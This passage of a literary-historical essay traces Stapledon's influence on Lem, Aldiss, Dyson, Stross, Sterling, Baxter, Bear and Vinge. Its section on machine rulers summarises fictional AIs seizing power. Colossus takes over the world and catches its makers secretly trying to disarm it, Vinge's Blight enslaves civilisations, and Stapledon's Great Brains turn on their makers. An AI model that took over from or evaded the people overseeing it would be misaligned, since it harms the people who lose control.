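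Philmus thought better of the other two. He found John Kinnaird, who died before his book came out, excellent on *Last and First Men* as a tragic myth in which whole species take the place of characters. Kinnaird believed, however, that Stapledon's sense of tragedy faded after 1935. Patrick McCarthy saw one continuous vision from the earliest poems onwards, and Philmus considered his book the best introduction available. Philmus himself thought that Stapledon remained loyal to spiritual values but lost confidence in them after 1939, and that none of the three critics had persistently asked what Stapledon was trying to do. McCarthy also set out what Philmus took to be the consensus on Stapledon's influence, in which Aldiss was not mentioned and the influence was negative on Lewis and positive chiefly on Clarke and Lem.

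*Hothouse* (1962) is a good place to look for Stapledon's influence on Aldiss's own fiction. The sun is close to exploding, the Earth has stopped turning, and a single banyan tree covers the daylit side. The few remaining humans are small, green and not very intelligent. A boy called Gren falls under the control of a morel, an intelligent fungus that settles on his head and thinks with his brain. By searching his inherited memories, the morel discovers that human intelligence came from fungi that lived inside the skulls of early primates, and that it faded when the ageing sun killed the fungi. At the end, life is leaving the dying Earth as spores that drift towards other stars.

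*Hothouse* shares with *Last and First Men* an immense time scale, the decline of the species and the seeding of the galaxy. The seeding is the closest likeness, since the sun is failing in both books. But the Last Men scatter their seeds on purpose, while the spores in *Hothouse* drift naturally. Gren could leave with them but chooses to stay in the jungle, where he expects to be comfortable for the rest of his life, a choice no Stapledon hero would make. *Last and First Men* also has a historian who understands its far future, whereas Aldiss's characters hardly know that there was a past. Aldiss knew Stapledon's book well and said it had influenced him, so *Hothouse* probably owes something to it. He is not known to have traced the spores, or any other part of the novel, to Stapledon.

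"Supertoys Last All Summer Long" (1969) is much further from Stapledon. A boy called David tries to write a letter telling his mother that he loves her, but cannot get it right. He does not know that he is an android, a substitute for the child his parents need official permission to have. The story covers one afternoon in one house, with no group mind and nothing resembling transcendence, and David wants only his mother's affection. The closest parallel in Stapledon is *Sirius*, in which a dog with artificially enhanced intelligence grows up in a human family and never quite belongs to it. Unlike David, Sirius knows what he is and thinks hard about it. Stanley Kubrick, who bought the film rights, thought of *Pinocchio*, a comparison Aldiss disliked. Nothing in the story needs Stapledon's influence to explain it, and no statement by Aldiss connects the two.

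### Stanisław Lem

The Polish writer Stanisław Lem (1921–2006) had a low opinion of most English-language science fiction but made an exception for Stapledon. Csicsery-Ronay (1986) reports in the *Editorial Introduction* to a special issue of *Science Fiction Studies* that Lem considered Stapledon the only significant writer in the field for half a century.

Lem made his most direct statement about influence in the same issue, in *Twenty-Two Answers and Two Postscripts*, a written interview with Csicsery-Ronay (1986). Csicsery-Ronay told him that his students read Lem's novels as a dialogue with Stapledon, and asked whether Stapledon's imaginary cosmos had affected them. Lem answered that reading Stapledon had "most likely" given him plenty of inspiration, especially through the variety of cultures and "the magnitude of their separateness". He counted Stapledon among the "true eye-openers",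 though he found many flaws in the writing, above all in *Odd John*.

Lem's "most likely" counts as an acknowledged debt, with some reservations. The question had suggested the answer, and Lem did not name any of his own books in reply. Earlier in the interview he had said that he could not tell how much he owed to whom and had never thought about it. But his answer carries some weight because he rejected other suggestions. When Csicsery-Ronay proposed Kafka and Pascal, Lem refused to be called Kafka's heir and said he didn't think he had ever read Pascal.

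Lem's essay on *Last and First Men* comes from *Fantastyka i futurologia* (1970), his long study of science fiction and forecasting. According to the summary in Science Fiction Studies' *Article Abstracts* (1986), he admired the book's overall design, in which civilisations rise and fall irregularly, by probability, with no historical law leading them to a goal, and each can realise only a few of humanity's many contradictory possibilities. Lem thought most science fiction just extends a current trend and ignores what new technology does to a society.

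Lem also had serious objections. He most doubted the way Stapledon repeatedly destroys a civilisation so thoroughly that only biology connects it with the next. He also objected that Stapledon did not understand that technology grows exponentially. Stapledon allowed two billion years for inventions that in several cases arrived within decades. He therefore never described a civilisation that has to regulate its technology to survive it, and his humanity is a lonely Sisyphus that keeps rising from nothing and falling back.

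Lem (1987) devoted an essay, *On Stapledon's Star Maker*, to the novel. Csicsery-Ronay translated it for the March 1987 issue of the journal, and two later anthologies reprinted it. Lem knew Stapledon's work closely by 1970, but it is much less certain how much of it he knew when he wrote *Solaris* (1961).

*Solaris* is about a planet covered by a single living ocean. Scientists have studied it for generations without finding out what it thinks, or whether it is aware of them. It begins to send the crew of a research station exact copies of people from their memories, and the psychologist Kris Kelvin lives with a copy of his dead wife. The living stars of *Star Maker* are almost as strange, and the peoples of the galaxy take ages to notice that the stars have minds.

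A more specific similarity appears in the last chapter, where Kelvin imagines a god who is imperfect by nature, who does not know everything and makes mistakes. He wonders whether the ocean might be such a god in its infancy. Stapledon's creator also begins as a kind of child, whose first universes are simple experiments, and he learns from their faults. Very few earlier novels have anything like this, so it is better evidence of Stapledon's influence than the ocean itself.

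The claim that Lem's *Solaris* depends on Stapledon is unproven, and the dates count against it. Darko Suvin, in an essay on *Solaris*, lists Stapledon among Lem's antecedents, along with Jules Verne, Wells and the Czech writer Karel Čapek, but does not say when Lem read him. Franz Rottensteiner, Lem's literary agent, says that Lem knew no modern Western science fiction until the late 1950s. If that includes Stapledon, Lem had perhaps two or three years to read *Star Maker* before finishing *Solaris*, and no known statement shows that he did. The books also disagree on whether alien minds can be understood. Stapledon's explorers can enter almost any mind by telepathy, given enough time and sympathy, while in *Solaris* a century of effort achieves nothing.

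Stapledon's influence is more plausible in "The New Cosmogony", from *A Perfect Vacuum* (1971), because Lem had written about him at length by then. The story is written as a Nobel Prize lecture by a physicist, Testa, who argues that the laws of nature are the work of the oldest civilisations in the universe. They have kept light slow and the galaxies moving apart so that younger civilisations cannot form alliances. In *Star Maker* the worlds overcome distance and join in the cosmic mind, whereas Lem's civilisations have made distance permanent and do not speak even to one another. The story extends to the whole universe the "separateness" that Lem credited Stapledon with showing him, although he did not name the story when he said so.

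### Golem XIV and the Great Brains

Lem published part of *Golem XIV* in 1973 and the complete book in 1981. The title character is a computer that the American military builds to plan its strategy. It soon loses interest in war, takes up philosophy, and lectures to scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It tells them that evolution did not aim at human beings, who are only a means for the genetic code to copy itself, and that they will have to give up being human if they want to understand more. It believes intelligence develops in stages separated by barriers, and that a mind must rebuild itself to cross one and may not survive. Eventually it stops talking, and nobody knows whether it has moved to a higher stage or destroyed itself in the attempt.

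Like the first Great Brain, Golem outgrows its teachers, cares mainly for knowledge and runs into a limit. Unlike the Great Brains, it has no wish to rule anyone, and it treats its listeners with distant courtesy. It also doesn't miss having a body, because it regards the human body as a large part of the human problem.

Golem also develops much faster than the Great Brain, leaving its builders behind within a few years rather than decades. This is roughly the correction one would expect from a critic who had faulted Stapledon for not seeing how fast technology grows.

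When Csicsery-Ronay asked Lem why his later books were so full of geniuses, including Golem, Lem did not mention the Great Brains. He replied that he had chosen difficult problems and needed the best minds available to work on them, just as a patient with a kidney complaint needs a urologist and not a cobbler. He had also been thinking about artificially heightened intelligence for years. SF Encyclopedia's *Lem, Stanisław* traces the theme in his fiction of this period to *Summa technologiae* (1964), his survey of future technologies, where he called it "intellectronics". Golem resembles the Great Brains, but Lem's own earlier work explains most of the resemblance.

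## Machine minds and transcendence in later fiction

Stapledon's superminds were all alive, whereas most in recent science fiction run on computers. One line of influence connects the two, starting with a remark in *Star Maker* about collecting sunlight.

### From light traps to Matrioshka brains

At the height of their power, the worlds of *Star Maker* surround every solar system with "a gauze of light traps", which catches the energy that would otherwise escape into space, so the whole galaxy grows dimmer. Stapledon describes this in about a sentence. *Olaf Stapledon's Cosmology of Peace*, in The Nation, says its critic had always assumed, from what people said about the book, that it was about one of these structures.

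In 1960 the physicist Freeman Dyson turned the idea into a proposal for astronomers. He reasoned that a growing industrial civilisation would eventually want all the light of its star, and would build a shell of habitats and collectors to capture it. He calculated that Jupiter's mass would make a shell two or three metres thick at twice the Earth's distance from the sun. The shell would have to give off as much energy as it took in, but as heat, so Dyson wanted astronomers to look for infrared sources as well as listen for radio messages. Big Think's *Why create a Matrioshka Brain* quotes the passage in which he suggests this.

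Dyson acknowledged his debt in his autobiographical *Disturbing the Universe* (1979). Some science fiction writers had credited him with the invention, and he corrected them: "In fact, I took the idea from Olaf Stapledon" (quoted in Dainton, *Life without Space*). He also proposed "Stapledon sphere" as a better name, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Dyson, Freeman J*. The acknowledgement came nineteen years after the paper, but Dyson had nothing to gain by giving up credit for one of his best-known ideas. He credited Stapledon even though Bernal had also suggested using the stars as heat engines.

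In the 1990s, the computer scientist Robert Bradbury proposed turning structures like Stapledon's light traps and Dyson's shell into a thinking machine. Members of the Extropians mailing list, where people discussed nanotechnology and uploading minds, had imagined "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a planet. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) told them the idea was obsolete. A computer that size would melt if it used all the power of a star, and a solid one would waste most of its energy pumping coolant around. He preferred many thin shells, one inside another. The innermost runs on starlight and gives off waste heat, the next runs on that heat and gives off cooler heat, and so on outwards. Bradbury called this a Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls.

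Charles Stross, a novelist based in Scotland, used both ideas in *Accelerando* (2005). In a speech quoted in Call to Reason's *A Book*, a character wants to dismantle the Moon and Mars to build "Matrioshka brains, Russian doll Dyson spheres the size of solar systems". Stross could easily have met Bradbury's idea on the Extropians list, since Finney (2002), in *Toast, by Charlie Stross*, calls him a member. However, Bradbury's 1999 message may not have been the source, because Stross says he wrote the novel's opening in 1998.

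*Accelerando* follows three generations of one family. *HADRON AGE SF (42)* (Glenn, 2022) describes Manfred Macx as a "venture altruist". He helps the uploaded minds of spiny lobsters escape human interference. By his grandson's time, machine intelligences are taking the inner planets apart and turning them into "computronium", matter arranged to do as much computing as possible, and the remaining humans have to get out of the way.

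Fourmilab's *Reading List* (2011) describes this as the transcendence of the human species. But Stross, posting as cstross on Hacker News in 2026, insisted that the book was not optimistic about technology, since by the end "our entire species is extinct" and survives only as simulations or memories. That outcome is much closer to Stapledon than the ending of *Childhood's End* is, because nobody in Stapledon transcends for good either. However, the worlds of *Star Maker* find one another by telepathy and join together, while Stross's giant brains mostly stay in their home systems because they depend on fast connections, and the links between stars are too slow and carry too little data.

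The chain shows that Stapledon influenced one object in Stross's novel, at three removes, but not that Stross took anything else from him. In the Science Fiction Book Club's *Interview with Charles Stross* (2025), Stross said that without human protagonists he would be "as dry as Olaf Stapledon", so he evidently knows the books. He credited two writers, Iain Banks and Bruce Sterling, with revolutionising space opera.

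### Sterling, Baxter and Bear

The SF Encyclopedia lists Bruce Sterling and Stephen Baxter among the writers indebted to Stapledon, without details of what they owe him. Sterling, an American, acknowledged a debt in his preface to *Mirrorshades* (1986), an anthology of cyberpunk, the 1980s movement that mixed computers with street life. He included "the cosmic outlook of Olaf Stapledon" in a long list of the movement's older influences. The acknowledgement is real but slight, because Sterling was speaking for the whole movement and named no book by Stapledon.

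His novel *Schismatrix* (1985) gives some idea of what he may have meant. Two factions compete to remake humanity in the colonies of the solar system. The Shapers use genetics and psychological training, and the Mechanists use software and artificial body parts. Abelard Lindsay lives among them for well over a century and sees humanity split into many kinds, including people redesigned for the ocean under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. Stapledon also fitted new human species to new planets, but his mostly follow one another over millions of years, while Sterling's appear side by side in one man's lifetime.

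At the end of *Schismatrix*, a bodiless alien offers to show Lindsay the universe, and he leaves his body to go with it. The narrator of *Star Maker* also travels without his body. Unlike that narrator, Lindsay goes as a sightseer with no interest in final answers, and he doesn't join a group mind or meet a creator. The preface makes it plausible that Stapledon influenced this scene, although Sterling is not known to have said so.

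There is weaker evidence that Stapledon influenced Baxter, an English writer of hard science fiction (the kind that tries to keep to known science). Baxter wrote a paper for the British Interplanetary Society's journal about Stapledon and the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of other civilisations in so old a galaxy. But he is not known to have traced any of his novels to Stapledon.

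In Stephen Baxter's *The Time Ships* (1995), a sequel to Wells's *The Time Machine*, the Time Traveller sets off again and finds that the Morlocks have become civilised and enclosed the sun in a shell. Later he reaches a frozen Earth run by the Constructors, each made of countless tiny machines. Humans built the Constructors' ancestors and have since disappeared from the planet. The Constructors can pool their minds at will, rather like Stapledon's Last Men, but they do it by exchanging data. They travel to the beginning of time in search of a better universe, whereas Stapledon's cosmic mind wants to meet whoever made this one.

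By 1995 Baxter could have taken the shell from Dyson or from dozens of other novels, and he openly modelled the book on Wells. The Constructors' ambition is the book's most Stapledonian element, but the resemblance doesn't establish influence. Baxter told James Palmer in an interview that the universe is "an active character" in hard science fiction and crowds out humanity a bit. He was describing the whole genre, but the remark would also be a fair defence of *Star Maker*.

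Discussing *City at the End of Time* (2008), his homage to earlier writers, the American novelist Greg Bear told Locus that "the master of them all is Olaf Stapledon". Bear had read Stapledon since he was sixteen, and every time he reread him he found ideas he thought he had invented himself, such as artificial matter. So writers can repeat Stapledon's ideas, and perhaps borrow them, without realizing it.

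Critics can also be too quick to infer influence from a resemblance. In *Star Maker* the creator makes early universes out of music, and their inhabitants move up and down in pitch instead of through space. The Oxford philosopher Peter Strawson described a very similar world of pure sound in *Individuals* (1959), to ask whether beings without space could believe in things that exist unheard. According to Dainton, Strawson twice told a colleague that he had never read Stapledon. Strawson may have read the book and forgotten it, as Dainton suggests. But if two people can independently arrive at an idea this odd, a shared interest in giant computers is weak evidence of influence.

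### Vernor Vinge and the singularity

Vernor Vinge (1944–2024), an American mathematician and computer scientist, wrote about the "technological singularity", the point at which technology produces minds greater than ours and the future becomes unknowable to us. In a 2003 interview with Jayme Lynn Blaschke, he said he liked "grand sweep stories such as Olaf Stapledon wrote" but found that they conflicted with the singularity. Interstellar empires now seemed to him likely to come after the human era, and neither he nor his readers were post-human.

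In a later interview, *time will tell*, Marshall asked Vinge how far his books responded to other people's. Vinge said his great inspirations for ideas about mind were Poul Anderson, Clarke and Isaac Asimov, and added that he would bet almost everyone had encountered Stapledon's vision. Vinge admired Stapledon's scale but credited Clarke for ideas about minds, and Clarke had in turn credited Stapledon. Some of Stapledon's influence may have reached Vinge through Clarke, but Vinge's two remarks do not support a stronger claim.

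In Vinge's *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the Powers are superhuman machine intelligences. Vinge divides the galaxy into zones that limit how far minds and machines can develop, and the Powers live in the outermost one. He told Blaschke that the zones were a "gimmick", which let him write space opera about characters readers could still understand. A Power seldom lasts more than about ten years before it disappears or stops answering. One of them, the Blight, takes over whole civilisations and uses their people as tools. The mad empires of *Star Maker* do the same more slowly.

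Vinge's novel most resembles Stapledon's work in its doglike aliens, the Tines, rather than in its computers. Tines live in packs of about four to eight, and each pack is one person whose members think together through high-pitched sound. A pack can survive the death of its members by taking in new ones, as can the groups of the Last Men. But each of the Last Men is a complete person, while a Tine alone is hardly more than an animal. *Star Maker* has a nearer equivalent in its flocks of tiny birdlike creatures, which form a single mind by radio. Vinge is not known to have said where he got the idea for the Tines.

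### What computers changed

When Stapledon wrote, nerve tissue was the only material known to think. He imagined it enlarged in the Great Brains and linked by telepathy in the Last Men. Once computers existed, writers no longer needed telepathy to join a million minds, because they could imagine machine minds that could be copied, sped up and connected by cable or laser.

The change also shortened the time scale. The Great Brains' research lasts thousands of years, whereas the Blight grows from a buried program to a superhuman intelligence in hours or days. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination* reports that many leading science fiction writers have become unwilling to speculate more than twenty years ahead.

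Vinge told Marshall that most people would feel "warm and happy" about the singularity if it were 100,000 years away and the result of long human striving, but they find it unsettling because it might come before they retire. In Stapledon's best cases, a species has ages to prepare for a higher form of mind and does much of the work itself. In *Accelerando*, humans are still arguing when their successors begin dismantling the planets.

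Some later versions do not make this break. Vinge listed five ways the singularity might happen. In one, humanity and the internet together become a superhuman being, and in another, people improve their own brains. Bear's *Blood Music* (1985) keeps the living tissue but speeds it up. A researcher turns his own blood cells into tiny computers, which soon dissolve most North Americans into a single thinking mass that preserves their minds.

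### The Great Brains and machine rulers

The story of the Great Brains turning on the Third Men reads like an early version of a now familiar plot. In D. F. Jones's *Colossus* (1966), the American government hands its missiles to a computer, which joins forces with its Soviet counterpart and takes over the world. When its makers secretly try to disarm the missiles, it catches them. The Third Men also gave power to the Great Brains because their advice was good, and believed for too long that they could cut off the Brains' supplies. In Harlan Ellison's story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream" (1967), a computer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torment. The Great Brains kept captives too, though for research and without hatred.

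Neither Jones nor Ellison is known to have mentioned Stapledon. They also didn't need him for the basic plot, since artificial workers had already wiped out almost all of humanity in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.*

The comparison also fails at several points. The Great Brains cannot copy themselves or improve at electronic speed, and they depend on slaves to feed them. Their makers wanted pure intellect and got it, so the Brains never escape control through a fault in their instructions. Above all, they find out what they lack and build the Fifth Men to make up for it, whereas few machine rulers in later fiction ever conclude that they were a mistake.

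### How large an influence?

Amis's omission of Stapledon from *New Maps of Hell* (1960) suggests that he had a modest reputation among magazine readers at the time, but it is poor evidence about his influence. Dyson published his paper that same year, Clarke had already written *Childhood's End*, and most of the writers in this section had not yet started their careers.

Alexei and Cory Panshin were harsher in *The World Beyond the Hill* (1989), their history of science fiction as a quest for transcendence. They compared Stapledon unfavourably with E. E. Smith, an American author of space adventures, and decided that he lacked the depth of vision and power of imagination "necessary to alter [his] attitudes". The SF Encyclopedia, which quotes this, suggests that being noticed in such terms is a pyrrhic victory. The attitudes seem to be Stapledon's own. If so, the Panshins were judging his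 imagination, and he could still have influenced other writers.

A better argument is that people who knew real computers did not need Stapledon's tower full of brain tissue to imagine a machine that could outthink its makers. Vinge told Blaschke that people who think about technical progress run into the singularity "for the most part independently", and he credited the statistician I. J. Good with a very clear account of it in the 1960s. Stross said that by the late 1990s the direction of events was obvious. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, told Web of Stories that Stapledon was early and a sort of pioneer, but that he himself preferred Clarke's treatment of the future.

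The SF Encyclopedia, however, judges that Stapledon's influence on the concepts of genre science fiction, "both direct and indirect", is probably second only to that of H. G. Wells. This claim also covers galactic empires, genetic engineering and the colonisation of other worlds, and it is easier to believe for those than for computers. It is also hard to disprove, because it includes indirect influence. The Dyson sphere is the best example of such influence, because many writers have used one in a story without having read *Star Maker*.
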